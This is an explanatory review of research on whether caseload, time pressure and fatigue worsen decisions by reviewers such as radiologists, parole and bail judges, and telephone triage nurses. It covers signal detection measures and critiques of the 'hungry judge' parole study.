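# Workload, time pressure and decision quality in professional reviewers

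## What would it mean for a reviewer to decide worse under load?

Radiologists, disability benefits judges, patent examiners and parole boards all judge cases one after another. People have recently begun to do similar work for AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves but ask for approval before certain steps. A common worry is that reviewers decide worse when they have more cases or less time for each. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) puts the growth in radiologists' workload at 10–12% a year, with no matching growth in staff. It is harder to establish whether reviewers' decisions suffer, partly because "workload" and "worse" can each mean several things.

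### Four things that "workload" runs together

Caseload is the number of cases a reviewer has to decide in a stated period, such as a shift or a year. Time per case is how long the reviewer has for one decision. Time on task is how long the reviewer has been deciding cases since the last break or the start of the session. People often confuse time on task with the hour of the day, which matters separately because the body has a daily rhythm. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that performance in laboratory tests generally improves over the day and declines at night, with some evidence of a dip after lunch.

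Suppose a reviewer has 60 cases in a seven-hour shift, at seven minutes each, and her employer raises the number to 84. She can cut her time to five minutes per case, or keep to seven and work for almost ten hours. Caseload rises by 40% either way, but there is no reason to expect the same errors from hurrying as from working a longer day. Time on task grows even without a rise in caseload, going from nothing to several hours over a quiet day.

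In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) separated time on task from time of day. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, where the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. During the overlap, nurses who have worked for hours and nurses who have just started take calls from the same stream of callers. Without a comparison like this, a difference between decisions at nine and decisions at four could come from tiredness, the body clock or a different kind of caller in the afternoon.

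### Misses, false alarms and the decision threshold

A reviewer who must approve or reject cases can let through one that she should have stopped or flagged, which is a miss, or stop or flag a sound one, which is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that she catches, and specificity is the share of sound cases that she lets through. Calculating either requires a reference standard, which is an independent source of the right answer.

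Both kinds of error depend on the decision threshold, which is how much evidence a reviewer wants before rejecting. In signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements under uncertainty, each case leaves an impression of some strength. Bad cases tend to leave a stronger impression of trouble than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects any case whose impression exceeds her threshold. She may start to miss more bad cases because she has become less able to tell them from sound ones, or because she has raised her threshold. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the share of bad cases caught falls either way, so this figure alone cannot show which has happened. The false alarm rate can, because it rises when the reviewer becomes less able to tell the groups apart and falls when she only becomes more reluctant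 to reject.

In an invented example, an organisation tracks only its reviewers' approval rate. Of 1,000 requests, 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. Three reviewers go through them. One is fresh, one has become more lenient, and one has become less able to tell harmful requests from sound ones.

| | Fresh | More lenient | Less able to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 10 |
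| Misses | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 980) | 49 | 20 | 55 |
| Requests approved | 935 | 968 | 935 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% | 94% |
| All decisions correct | 94.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

A manager who saw only the number of approvals would notice the lenient reviewer but see no change in the third, who approves exactly as many requests as the fresh reviewer even though her misses have risen from 4 to 10. The share of correct decisions is not a much better measure, because it is highest for the lenient reviewer, and someone who approved everything without reading it would score 98%.

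The last row shows how well each reviewer separates the two groups, regardless of her threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of bad cases caught, F is the share of sound cases wrongly rejected, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. (Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", but "discrimination" is safer because "sensitivity" can also mean the share of bad cases caught.) The lenient reviewer's d′ is slightly below the fresh reviewer's, but with only 20 harmful requests, catching one more would close most of the gap, so nearly all of the change is in her threshold.

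The lenient reviewer has 4 more misses and 29 fewer false alarms, so she has become worse only if a miss does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. The third reviewer has more of both errors, and is worse however they are weighted.

Real reviewers differ in both respects. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Their summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The role of diagnostic skill*, describes data on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where chance largely determined which radiologist read which X-ray. Among radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia equally often, those at the 90th percentile for misses had a miss rate 0.7 percentage points above those at the 10th. The third reviewer in the example differs from the fresh one by a similar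 amount, 0.6 points (10 misses in 1,000 against 4). Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more, which is hard to explain if they are all equally skilled. Radiologists on average treat a miss as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the less skilled ones, knowing the danger of a miss, lower their thresholds to compensate.

These are differences between people, so they don't show the effect of load. But a reviewer who notices that she is tired could well likewise start rejecting more, and her approval rate would then fall while her discrimination got worse. The approval rate can rise, fall or stay the same while review deteriorates.

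### Three hypotheses about why load might matter

The most familiar explanation is hurry. In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two slightly unequal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took, a relationship psychologists now call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the standard account of it to a statistical procedure for judging a batch of goods, in which an inspector tests items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence for accepting or refusing the batch is strong enough. Stopping early saves time but makes it more likely that a few unrepresentative items will decide the verdict. Heitz calls this stopping point a threshold too, but it is the amount of evidence of any kind that a person gathers before answering, whereas the decision threshold above is the amount of evidence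 of trouble a person needs before saying no.

People under a deadline may also mix snap guesses with considered answers. In one experiment that Heitz describes, people did this, but when the task was harder, accuracy still depended on time even after the experimenter excluded the guesses. A manager who sees an average of three minutes per case therefore can't tell whether a reviewer spent three minutes on each case or six minutes on half of them and guessed almost instantly on the rest. Either way, the hypothesis predicts that more time per case will help until the reviewer has learned all she can from the file, and that a break will not help if she returns to the same pace.

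Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many effortful decisions in a row pushes later ones toward the default, the option that takes the least effort or needs no justification. In its usual form, it also predicts a recovery after a break. What counts as the default varies with the job. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 loan applications at a bank and treated refusal as the default, but for a patent examiner, who has to give reasons for a rejection, the default may be to grant. Andersson and colleagues used each nurse's own most frequent choice. They also object, with some justification, that researchers seldom say in advance which way fatigue should push decisions and find it easy to explain the direction afterwards. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025)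 covered 82 studies and found significant effects in 45% of the quantitative tests. It also found that decision fatigue was inconsistently defined, so the tests may not all concern the same phenomenon.

The third candidate is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect rare targets less often the longer they work on a task. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with people who watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), the decline was robust after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

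Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about what exactly declines. Some experimenters found a real loss of discrimination, others only a growing reluctance to report a target. Vigilance researchers call a reluctant observer "conservative", though at an approval desk the same reluctance makes a reviewer lenient. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions seemed to favour a loss of discrimination, with an average effect size of 0.71. But many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has little room to fall. A change in the threshold for reporting then shows up only as fewer catches, which the formula for d′ turns into an apparent loss of discrimination. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group they added lures, words for creatures without four legs, which tempted people into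 false alarms. When they compared only targets with lures, they still found the shift in threshold but no loss of discrimination. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think they justify dismissing every reported loss, which seems right given how many kinds of task the literature covers.

A reviewer may also stop reading requests for a while. If the fresh reviewer from the example approves every fourth request without reading it, she now catches 12 harmful requests on average and wrongly rejects about 37 sound ones. Her measured d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and her threshold appears to rise, although she judges the requests she does read just as well as before.

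A break relieves both decision fatigue and the vigilance decrement, so an improvement after lunch cannot show which one caused the earlier errors, though the direction of those errors sometimes can. If refusal is the default, decision fatigue should produce more refusals late in a session, and so more false alarms, while a vigilance decrement should let more bad cases through. If approval is the default and bad cases are rare, both should produce more approvals and more misses. Separating them then requires another comparison, such as between an hour of hard decisions and an hour of easy ones.

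### What to ask of a study

In almost any study of workload, the cases may have changed along with the load, so it matters whether caseload or case order varied independently of the cases. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton recall a British analysis that found higher death rates among patients admitted to hospital at weekends. The finding was used to justify seven-day working, but those patients were sicker to begin with. Comparisons between reviewers carry a similar risk. In the pneumonia data, radiologists who read more chest X-rays were generally more skilled, so a careless analyst could conclude that a heavy caseload improves diagnosis. Time spent on a case is also hard to interpret when reviewers set their own pace, because hard cases take longer and lead to more errors.

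A study can count errors directly only if it has a reference standard for the correct decision. A study of parole can count denials, but no record shows which prisoners the board should have released. Radiology studies can check more decisions, since disease that a reader missed often comes to light later, and English breast screening data are regularly linked to the national cancer registry. Even then, the standard may cover only one kind of error. The pneumonia researchers could count patients who left undiagnosed and received the diagnosis within a few days, but they had to estimate unnecessary diagnoses with a statistical model.

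The number of errors found also depends on how hard someone looks for them, which may differ between busy and quiet periods. If 2% of decisions are wrong at all times, but a supervisor worried about busy days rechecks one case in five on those days and one in ten on quiet days, she will find twice as many errors per hundred decisions on busy days. Her worry will then seem justified. If a rush leaves her no time for rechecking, the bias is reversed, and she may miss a real decline in decision quality.

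Finally, do the researchers report the effect per case? A reviewer who makes one error in every hundred decisions has about a 39% chance of at least one error in a shift of 50 cases and about a 63% chance in a shift of 100. Someone who compares shifts with errors to shifts without will therefore find that the error shifts were busier on average, even if load had no effect on any single decision. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. The number of errors per shift matters to whoever deals with the consequences, but only the rate per case shows whether reviewers decide worse when they are busy.

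## Do judges deny parole because they need a meal break?

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards, which served four large prisons and handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a mid-morning snack (38 minutes on average) and lunch (57 minutes) divided the day into three sessions.

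At the start of each session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the next food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that decision fatigue led judges to refuse by default, because refusal leaves the prisoner where he is. Refusing did seem to take less effort. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average, with written verdicts of about 90 words, compared with 5.21 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones.

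The judges turned down 64.2% of requests, but in nearly half of these cases they set a date for another review, usually about a month later. About a fifth of the prisoners were asking for something smaller than parole, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device. The results hardly changed when the researchers analysed parole requests alone.

### What the researchers checked

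Approval rates could fall during a session because weaker cases come later, rather than because judges tire. Danziger and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a favourable ruling while the others stay fixed. They controlled for the judge, the severity of the crime, the months served, earlier prison terms, sex, ethnicity and whether a rehabilitation programme was waiting for the prisoner. The first cases in a session still did better than later ones, but the size of the advantage varied. Separately from a general decline over the day, the odds of a favourable ruling were about 18 times as high for the first case after lunch as for cases beyond the third in that session. For the first case of the day they were only about 2.3 times as high, and the third case after lunch had no advantage.

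A judge who had granted a large share of requests so far that day was more likely to grant the next one. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that judges have a rough quota of releases and refuse everyone once they have filled it, because a quota would have the opposite effect. All eight judges were more lenient at the beginning of a session than at the end, so the pattern did not come from one or two unusual judges.

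The researchers then asked whether the number of decisions mattered or only the time spent. When their model included both the number of cases and the minutes since the last break, only the number of cases made a difference. They took this as a hint that judges tire from making decisions rather than from the passing of time. However, the two measures were so closely correlated (0.72) that their effects are hard to separate.

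Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso acknowledged that they could not tell whether food or rest restored the judges' leniency, because every break combined the two. They also had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources. People who speak of a "hungry judge effect" are making a stronger claim than the researchers did.

### Did the weaker cases come later?

According to Danziger and colleagues, judges decided when to take a break without knowing what the next case would be. The order of cases depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. Nobody seems to have arranged cases to exploit the pattern, apparently because nobody knew about it. Of the 16 board members the researchers surveyed, 15 thought a case's position made no difference and one thought later prisoners did better.

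The first three and last three prisoners in a session also had similar records. They averaged 1.91 and 1.95 earlier prison terms respectively, and about 98% of each group had a rehabilitation programme. The first three had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have counted against them.

Other researchers doubted this account from the start. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, thought the result was too neat to be plausible. He suspected that the judges had ordered their cases in some way the researchers hadn't noticed. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

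A few months later, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed that in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They examined data from the original authors, obtained 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including three lawyers and a parole judge. They concluded that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. According to figures from their letter quoted by Chatziathanasiou (2022) in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had one. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first.

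If every prisoner early in a session had a lawyer and every prisoner at the end had none, the success rate on these figures would fall from 35% to 15% even with a judge who never tired. That is only about a third of the drop in the original study, so lawyers alone cannot explain the full drop in that study.

Danziger and colleagues replied that they had added legal representation to all their regressions, and that case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings, even when they left out the postponed decisions. Prisoners from the same prison appeared both before and after a break on all five days for which they had records of the prison. They also argued that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter, because over the 50 days they found only 39 instances of a lawyer with two clients on the same day and four of a lawyer with three.

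The reply did not report how large the effect of case order was after allowing for representation. An effect can shrink by half and remain statistically significant, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 65% was left. Five days out of 50 is also weak evidence about the order of prisons. The reply also leaves a problem in the original account unresolved. If a case's place depended on when the lawyer arrived, something else must have decided the place of prisoners who had no lawyer.

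### How long cases can imitate fatigue

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that approvals can fall during a session even if the cases come in random order and the judge never tires. He attributed this to selective dropout, a bias that arises when long cases are less likely to appear late in a session. Favourable rulings took about two minutes longer than unfavourable ones, so they tend to appear less often late in a session.

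He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% would end favourably, as in the real hearings. Each case took a random length of time, with averages taken from the original study. A simulated judge heard the cases in sessions of up to 60 minutes. If the next case would have run past the limit, she took her break first and began the next session with that case. She could do this without knowing how she would rule, as long as she could roughly estimate how long the case would take, perhaps from the amount of paper in the file.

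Suppose a judge has five minutes left before her break. Of every 100 cases that might come next, 36 would end favourably and 64 unfavourably. Only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones, so about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable cases fit. About 13% of the cases she hears before the break therefore end favourably, although she judges each one exactly as she would have an hour earlier. About 32 favourable and 35 unfavourable cases do not fit. She opens the next session with one of these, so its chance of success is about 48%. Approvals therefore fall before the break and jump after it, as they did in the real hearings.

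Danziger and colleagues had said that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, so Glöckner also simulated a judge without foresight, who stopped only after a case took her past the time limit. The fall in favourable rulings disappeared. A drop of about 15 percentage points returned when he let each ruling slightly resemble the previous one and removed the last 5% of cases in each session. Danziger and colleagues had trimmed their graph in the same way because few sessions were long enough to include the latest positions. The case that runs past the limit is likely to be long and therefore favourable, so removing it makes the end of the session look harsher than it was.

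The 12% and 46% also depend on how much case lengths vary. For that calculation Glöckner assumed a standard deviation of 2 minutes, to avoid generating many negative times, but in the real hearings it was about 5. He also ran a version with a skewed distribution, which has no negative times and is closer to the real spread. In that version, about 38% of favourable and 55% of unfavourable cases fit into five minutes, so the favourable share falls to 28% rather than 13%, and it would stay above 25% however little time remained. He reports a similar downward slope in both versions, but few simulated sessions lasted long enough to include the latest positions, so the rates there fluctuated by chance. With realistic case lengths, selective dropout probably explains less of the fall than the five-minute example suggests.

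There is some sign of it in the real hearings, though. Danziger and colleagues found that the kind of case judges had just heard did not affect whether they stopped for a meal, but judges who had granted more requests that day were more likely to stop. After the same number of cases, the odds of stopping were about 1.7 times as high for a judge who had granted 60% of requests as for one who had granted 20%. Cases heard late in a session therefore come disproportionately from days when the judge was refusing most people anyway. Some of the regressions control for the share of requests granted so far, but the famous graph does not.

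Glöckner claimed only a partial explanation. His simulated sessions started with a success rate of about 45%, compared with about 65% in the real ones. Cases held over from an earlier session also can't easily explain the high success rate at the start of the day, since the judge would have had to postpone them to another day. He estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points. He could not test this on the original data because the people who had given the original researchers access did not let them share it.

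### A later set of hearings

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller fall in the same parole system, using newly collected case files from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of its four authors also worked on the original study. In 804 rulings on new parole requests, the success rate fell from about 60% early in a session to around 30% late in it. The researchers kept the final 5% of cases in each session, which they think may partly explain the smaller fall. With controls for the judge, the prisoner and the lawyer, each further case since the last break lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases.

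Meier and colleagues confirmed that prisoners heard later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer, the only one of 12 characteristics that differed clearly with position. The first three prisoners in a session were about 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the rest, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference in parole rate of about 3 points between early and late cases, so having a lawyer explains little of the fall in the parole rate in these hearings.

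They also tested whether judges managed their time as Glöckner had described. If judges had held long cases until after a break, the first cases of a session should have been longer than the last ones, but length hardly changed with position. The fall was about as steep when they left out the final case of every session, or the final five minutes. It was smaller but still large when they left out the last three cases. Planning around long cases therefore does not seem to be the main cause here.

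This is still a working paper, and a confidentiality agreement prevents the authors from sharing the data. They excluded 779 cases in which the judge postponed the decision for administrative reasons. These postponements became more common later in a session, but counting them as refusals made little difference to the estimates. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the Israel Prison Service set the order of cases at random, with occasional disruption when prison vans or lawyers were late. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended on when lawyers arrived. If the order was random, it is hard to see why prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard later.

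### Is the fall too large to be fatigue?

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread within each group, which is different from the d′ of signal detection theory. Glöckner converted the original result into d by comparing a success rate of 65% in the first case of a session with 5% in the last. The odds of success are 0.65/0.35 at the start and 0.05/0.95 at the end, so the starting odds are about 35 times as high. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 35 by √3/π gives a d of 1.96.

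The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in a 2017 blog post that no psychological mechanism could be that strong. A d of 2 is roughly the difference in height between Dutch men and women aged 21. If hunger affected people's minds this much, he wrote, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45", and doctors would long ago have stopped scheduling surgery before lunch. He also pointed out that people tend to feel sluggish after lunch, when these judges were most lenient. He concluded that the finding should be dismissed unless someone could explain how an effect could be so large. Laboratory effects of mental depletion are far smaller, if they exist at all.

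But d shrinks quickly as the comparison becomes less extreme. Danziger and colleagues mention in their supplement that the fall would be around 45 points instead of 65 if they plotted only the first 80% of each session. The table shows d for that figure and two others, calculated the same way.

| Comparison | Higher rate of favourable rulings | Lower rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last case of a session, as Glöckner calculated it | 65% | 5% | 1.96 |
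| First and last case, using 80% of each session (Danziger and colleagues) | 65% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Early and late cases in the newer data (Meier and colleagues) | 60% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Prisoners with and without a lawyer (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard) | 35% | 15% | 0.6 |

Lakens's argument is convincing against the claim that fatigue alone cut the parole rate from 65% to nearly zero. It is much weaker against a fall from 60% to 30%, which is about as large as the gap between prisoners with and without a lawyer. The comparison with height is also a little misleading, because d depends on how much the cases differ from one another. If many prisoners are borderline, a judge who becomes only slightly stricter will refuse many more of them, and d will be large.

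The sequence of rulings is harder to reconcile with fatigue. Meier and colleagues report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta re-examined the original data in 2017, reproduced the main pattern and again found no link between prisoners' characteristics and their place in the order. But at any given position in a session, a judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant it again, which did not fit the three researchers' formal model of a judge drifting towards the status quo. If granting parole is more tiring than refusing it, a judge who has just granted it should be more likely to refuse the next prisoner. Perhaps some judges are in a lenient mood for a while, or similar cases arrive together. The three researchers could not test other explanations, such as hunger or anger.

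### Which rulings were right?

Even if fatigue caused the whole fall, the 2011 data don't show whether any ruling was correct. Tired judges may have refused prisoners they should have released, or fresh judges may have been too lenient. Giving similar prisoners different rulings because of their place in the queue is unfair, but the inconsistency doesn't show which ruling was wrong.

In the newer data, Meier and colleagues found that a late position in the session hurt prisoners more if they had several previous prison terms, long sentences or a record of bad behaviour. Judges who had stopped paying attention to the files would probably treat good and bad records more alike as the session went on. These judges seem instead to have become stricter mainly with prisoners who had worse records, which suggests that they changed their decision threshold rather than lost the ability to tell cases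 apart.

Meier and colleagues also had data on which prisoners later returned to prison, the nearest thing to a reference standard in this setting. A prisoner was about 1 percentage point more likely to return for each position later in the session that their case was heard. They infer that early release prevents reoffending. If so, many of the late refusals did harm. Their main estimate is that release lowers a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 50 points either way. That effect is remarkably large, given that only 42% of the prisoners in the sample returned.

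Higher-risk prisoners may also have been heard later, which would raise both refusals and reoffending even if release had no effect on reoffending. The authors calculate that such hidden differences would have to be more than three times as strong as the recorded ones to account for their results. But even if they are right, reoffending cannot be an independent standard for judging a ruling when the ruling itself changes how likely the prisoner is to reoffend.

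Despite this, people still cite the study as proof that judges decide badly. Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and Chatziathanasiou counted 1,415 citations on Google Scholar by October 2021. He found it especially popular in writing about artificial intelligence in law. When critics worry that software such as COMPAS, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, may be biased, authors cite the study to suggest that software could still improve on human judges. The economist Jennifer Doleac argued in 2017 that critics of biased algorithms forget how biased people are, and gave the judges' harshness before lunch as an example.

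Chatziathanasiou objects that such doubtful evidence cannot justify a reform, and that making courts look worse than they are undermines trust in them. He cites a 2018 Facebook post in which the German far-right party AfD proposed putting judges on a diet to remedy lenient justice. He goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect, since Glöckner had left part of the fall unexplained and the newer hearings also show one. But he is right that the study is a poor argument for using software. A legislator choosing between a judge and a program would need to know how often each is wrong about the same prisoners, which a record of who got parole at what time of day does not include.

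## Do other judges and clinicians change their decisions as a session goes on?

If deciding one case after another makes judges fall back on refusal, the pattern should appear in other courts too. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) looked for it in 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a large, unnamed American city. That is almost 90 times as many decisions as in the original parole study. At an arraignment, a defendant appears before a judge for the first time after an arrest. The judge either releases the defendant unconditionally until the next court date or imposes a condition, usually bail, a deposit that the defendant loses by failing to return. These judges released 58% of defendants and set bail for 40%. Only about 7% of defendants given bail could pay it at the hearing, so setting bail usually sent the defendant to jail.

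### Bail hearings before and after a meal

This court's procedures avoid some of the problems with the parole data. One judge sat for a whole shift, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. with lunch at 1 p.m., or from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. with dinner at about 9:15, and rarely took any other break. Defendants generally came up in the order of their arrest, because the law required a hearing within 24 hours. Judges learned the details of a case only when it began, so they could not save long cases for after lunch. But Shroff and Vamvourellis relied on court and prosecution staff for this description, and could not check all of it against their records.

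Before any adjustment, the share of defendants released fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, and by almost 10 points between 5 and 6:30 in the evening. Fatigue may not explain these drops, because the cases also changed during a shift, including the share of felonies and the share of defendants with a public lawyer.

Shroff and Vamvourellis allowed for this with two statistical models, one of when each kind of case tends to come up and one of the chance of release at each time. The combined estimate is right if either model is correct, provided the records include everything that affects both timing and release. After this adjustment, the chance of release was about 6 percentage points lower at 1 p.m. than at 10 a.m., and about 6 points lower at 9:15 p.m. than at 6 p.m. It hardly changed during the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

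If decision fatigue caused the 6-point fall before lunch, the break should reverse it. In the half hour after a 75-minute lunch break, the release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than in the half hour before, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise. Even a 3-point rise would reverse only half of the fall since 10 a.m.

This comparison is also more trustworthy than the one across the morning. Whether a case comes up at 12:45 or at 2:30 depends on small delays, such as the time it takes to bring a defendant to court, so the defendants on either side of lunch should be alike even in ways that nobody recorded. The release rate fell during the morning and stayed low after lunch, as it would if the cases had gradually changed. If judges had run out of some mental resource, the rate should have recovered after lunch.

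Sluggishness after eating could hide judges' recovery from depletion, but it would have to cancel the recovery almost exactly, and the release rate would then have to stay level all afternoon while the sluggishness wore off and the judges tired again. Perhaps judges reach their lowest point before lunch and need longer than 75 minutes to recover. That would fit the figures, but it contradicts the claim that made the parole study famous, that a meal break restores judges. The release rate did not clearly change after dinner either, but that is weaker evidence because about 1% of arraignments took place during the dinner break, so some judges were evidently still working.

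Release may not be the harder choice for every defendant, so Shroff and Vamvourellis also measured how often judges followed the prosecutor's request in the 39,157 arraignments where they knew it. Judges agreed 99% of the time when prosecutors asked for release, and set bail of any amount 57% of the time when prosecutors asked for bail. If agreeing takes less effort, tired judges should agree more often, but agreement stayed level within each of the four sessions and did not clearly change after lunch.

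That is hard to reconcile with the 6-point fall in releases. In nearly all disagreements, the prosecutor wanted bail and the judge released the defendant, so if judges became harsher while prosecutors' requests stayed the same, the two would agree more often. Prosecutors may have asked for bail more often as the session went on, either because they were tired too or because later cases were more serious in ways that were not recorded. The requests were only available for 2013 to 2015, so a small rise in agreement could also have gone unnoticed.

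The choice of judge probably affected a defendant's chance of release more than the time of day did. Shroff and Vamvourellis compared 11 judges on similar cases, in which every defendant was a man with no previous convictions charged with misdemeanour assault. The judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points.

### Traffic tickets in Arkansas

In *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, Hemrajani and Hobert (2024) found a larger decline. They collected the traffic cases that courts in Pulaski County, Arkansas, closed in 2019 and 2020. Most drivers had paid their ticket, but 11,862 cases led to a hearing. (The paper gives the total number of cases as both 26,192 and 33,178.) At an arraignment in these courts, the judge hears the driver's plea and may dismiss some of the charges, often within about a minute. A judge told the researchers that confirming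 the charge is the easier choice, because the court normally accepts the police officer's account unless the driver contests it at trial.

The chance of dismissal at arraignment fell by about 3 percentage points with each hour of the session. The researchers' model predicts that judges would dismiss a typical speeding charge around 30% of the time at the start of a session and under 18% of the time at the end.

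The chief clerk and the lawyers on both sides described the order of cases as random. Clerks called drivers in the order they had processed them, regardless of the number or severity of the charges, except that school pupils could go first. This is better than an order that depends on lawyers, but it is not truly random. If clerks process drivers roughly as they arrive, and drivers who arrive early are also better prepared, judges will dismiss more charges early in the session even if they are no fresher then. Hemrajani and Hobert controlled for the type of offence, the judge, the number of charges, guilty pleas and whether the driver had a lawyer, but had no measure of preparation.

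Fines did not rise during a session, although the researchers had also predicted that tired judges would set higher ones. Drivers who pay without a hearing pay the legal maximum, so that amount should take the least thought to choose.

Dismissals did not fall at trials either. Hemrajani and Hobert suggest that judges decide more carefully there because a trial can last an hour or two and the driver faces punishment if the charge stands. That is plausible, but the study could also have missed a modest decline. Only 1,153 cases went to trial, with about 1,800 charges, compared with about 15,000 charges at arraignment, so the estimate for trials is roughly three times as uncertain.

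The study also cannot show whether a break helps, because Hemrajani and Hobert measured time from the start of each session, which treats 11 a.m. and 3:30 p.m. as the same point. Their model assumes that lunch restores judges and does not test whether it does. In one sentence of the conclusion, they write that judges became more likely to dismiss charges as they heard more cases. This is evidently a slip, because the main result, given in both the abstract and the results section, is that judges became less likely to do so.

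### Nurses on two telephone advice lines

Telephone advice lines offer a better test than most courts, because nurses do not know what the next caller will need. Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied 150 nurses on the Scottish line NHS 24 over two shifts each. They looked at whether the nurse in each of 3,948 incoming calls arranged for the caller to see another health professional within 12 hours. They considered this the safest choice and also the easiest, since the nurse can pass on the responsibility and does not have to give detailed advice. Nurses made this choice in 78% of calls.

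The odds of a referral rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%). According to the model, nurses referred 75.4% of callers just after one break and 82.0% just before the next, about two hours later. The number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no difference. Allan and colleagues concluded that frequent short breaks would improve nurses' decisions more than shorter shifts would.

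Busy periods could also explain the pattern. The researchers had no record of breaks, so they counted any gap of at least 15 minutes between calls as a break. Such gaps are less common when the line is busy. At the busiest times, NHS 24 also put urgent callers through first, while nurses rang the others back later. The researchers excluded these return calls, which made up about a quarter of all calls. A nurse who has gone two hours without a gap is therefore probably working through a busy period, when the calls that reach her directly are more urgent than usual. She would refer more of them even if she were not tired. Allan and colleagues adjusted for the hour of the day, but how busy the line is at a given hour can vary from day to day. They had no data on what callers said, so they could not rule out this explanation.

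Andersson and colleagues ran their Swedish study as a registered report, in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers see the data. They practised on an earlier set of 203,100 judgements and fixed their hypotheses and rules for excluding calls in advance. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only the small part of the data that allowed a fair comparison.

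One comparison used 9,648 calls from afternoons when two shifts overlapped. By then, morning-shift nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked about half an hour and taken 4. The other comparison used busy runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. In both, the researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent, on a scale from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"), and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

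Neither prediction held. During the overlap, the nurses who had worked for longer gave slightly higher urgency ratings than the fresh nurses (d = 0.05, 95% interval −0.002 to 0.102). The top of that interval is about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale. Their odds of giving their usual rating were 1.07 times those of the fresh nurses (interval 0.94 to 1.20). Around breaks, both differences were slightly in the opposite direction to what decision fatigue predicts.

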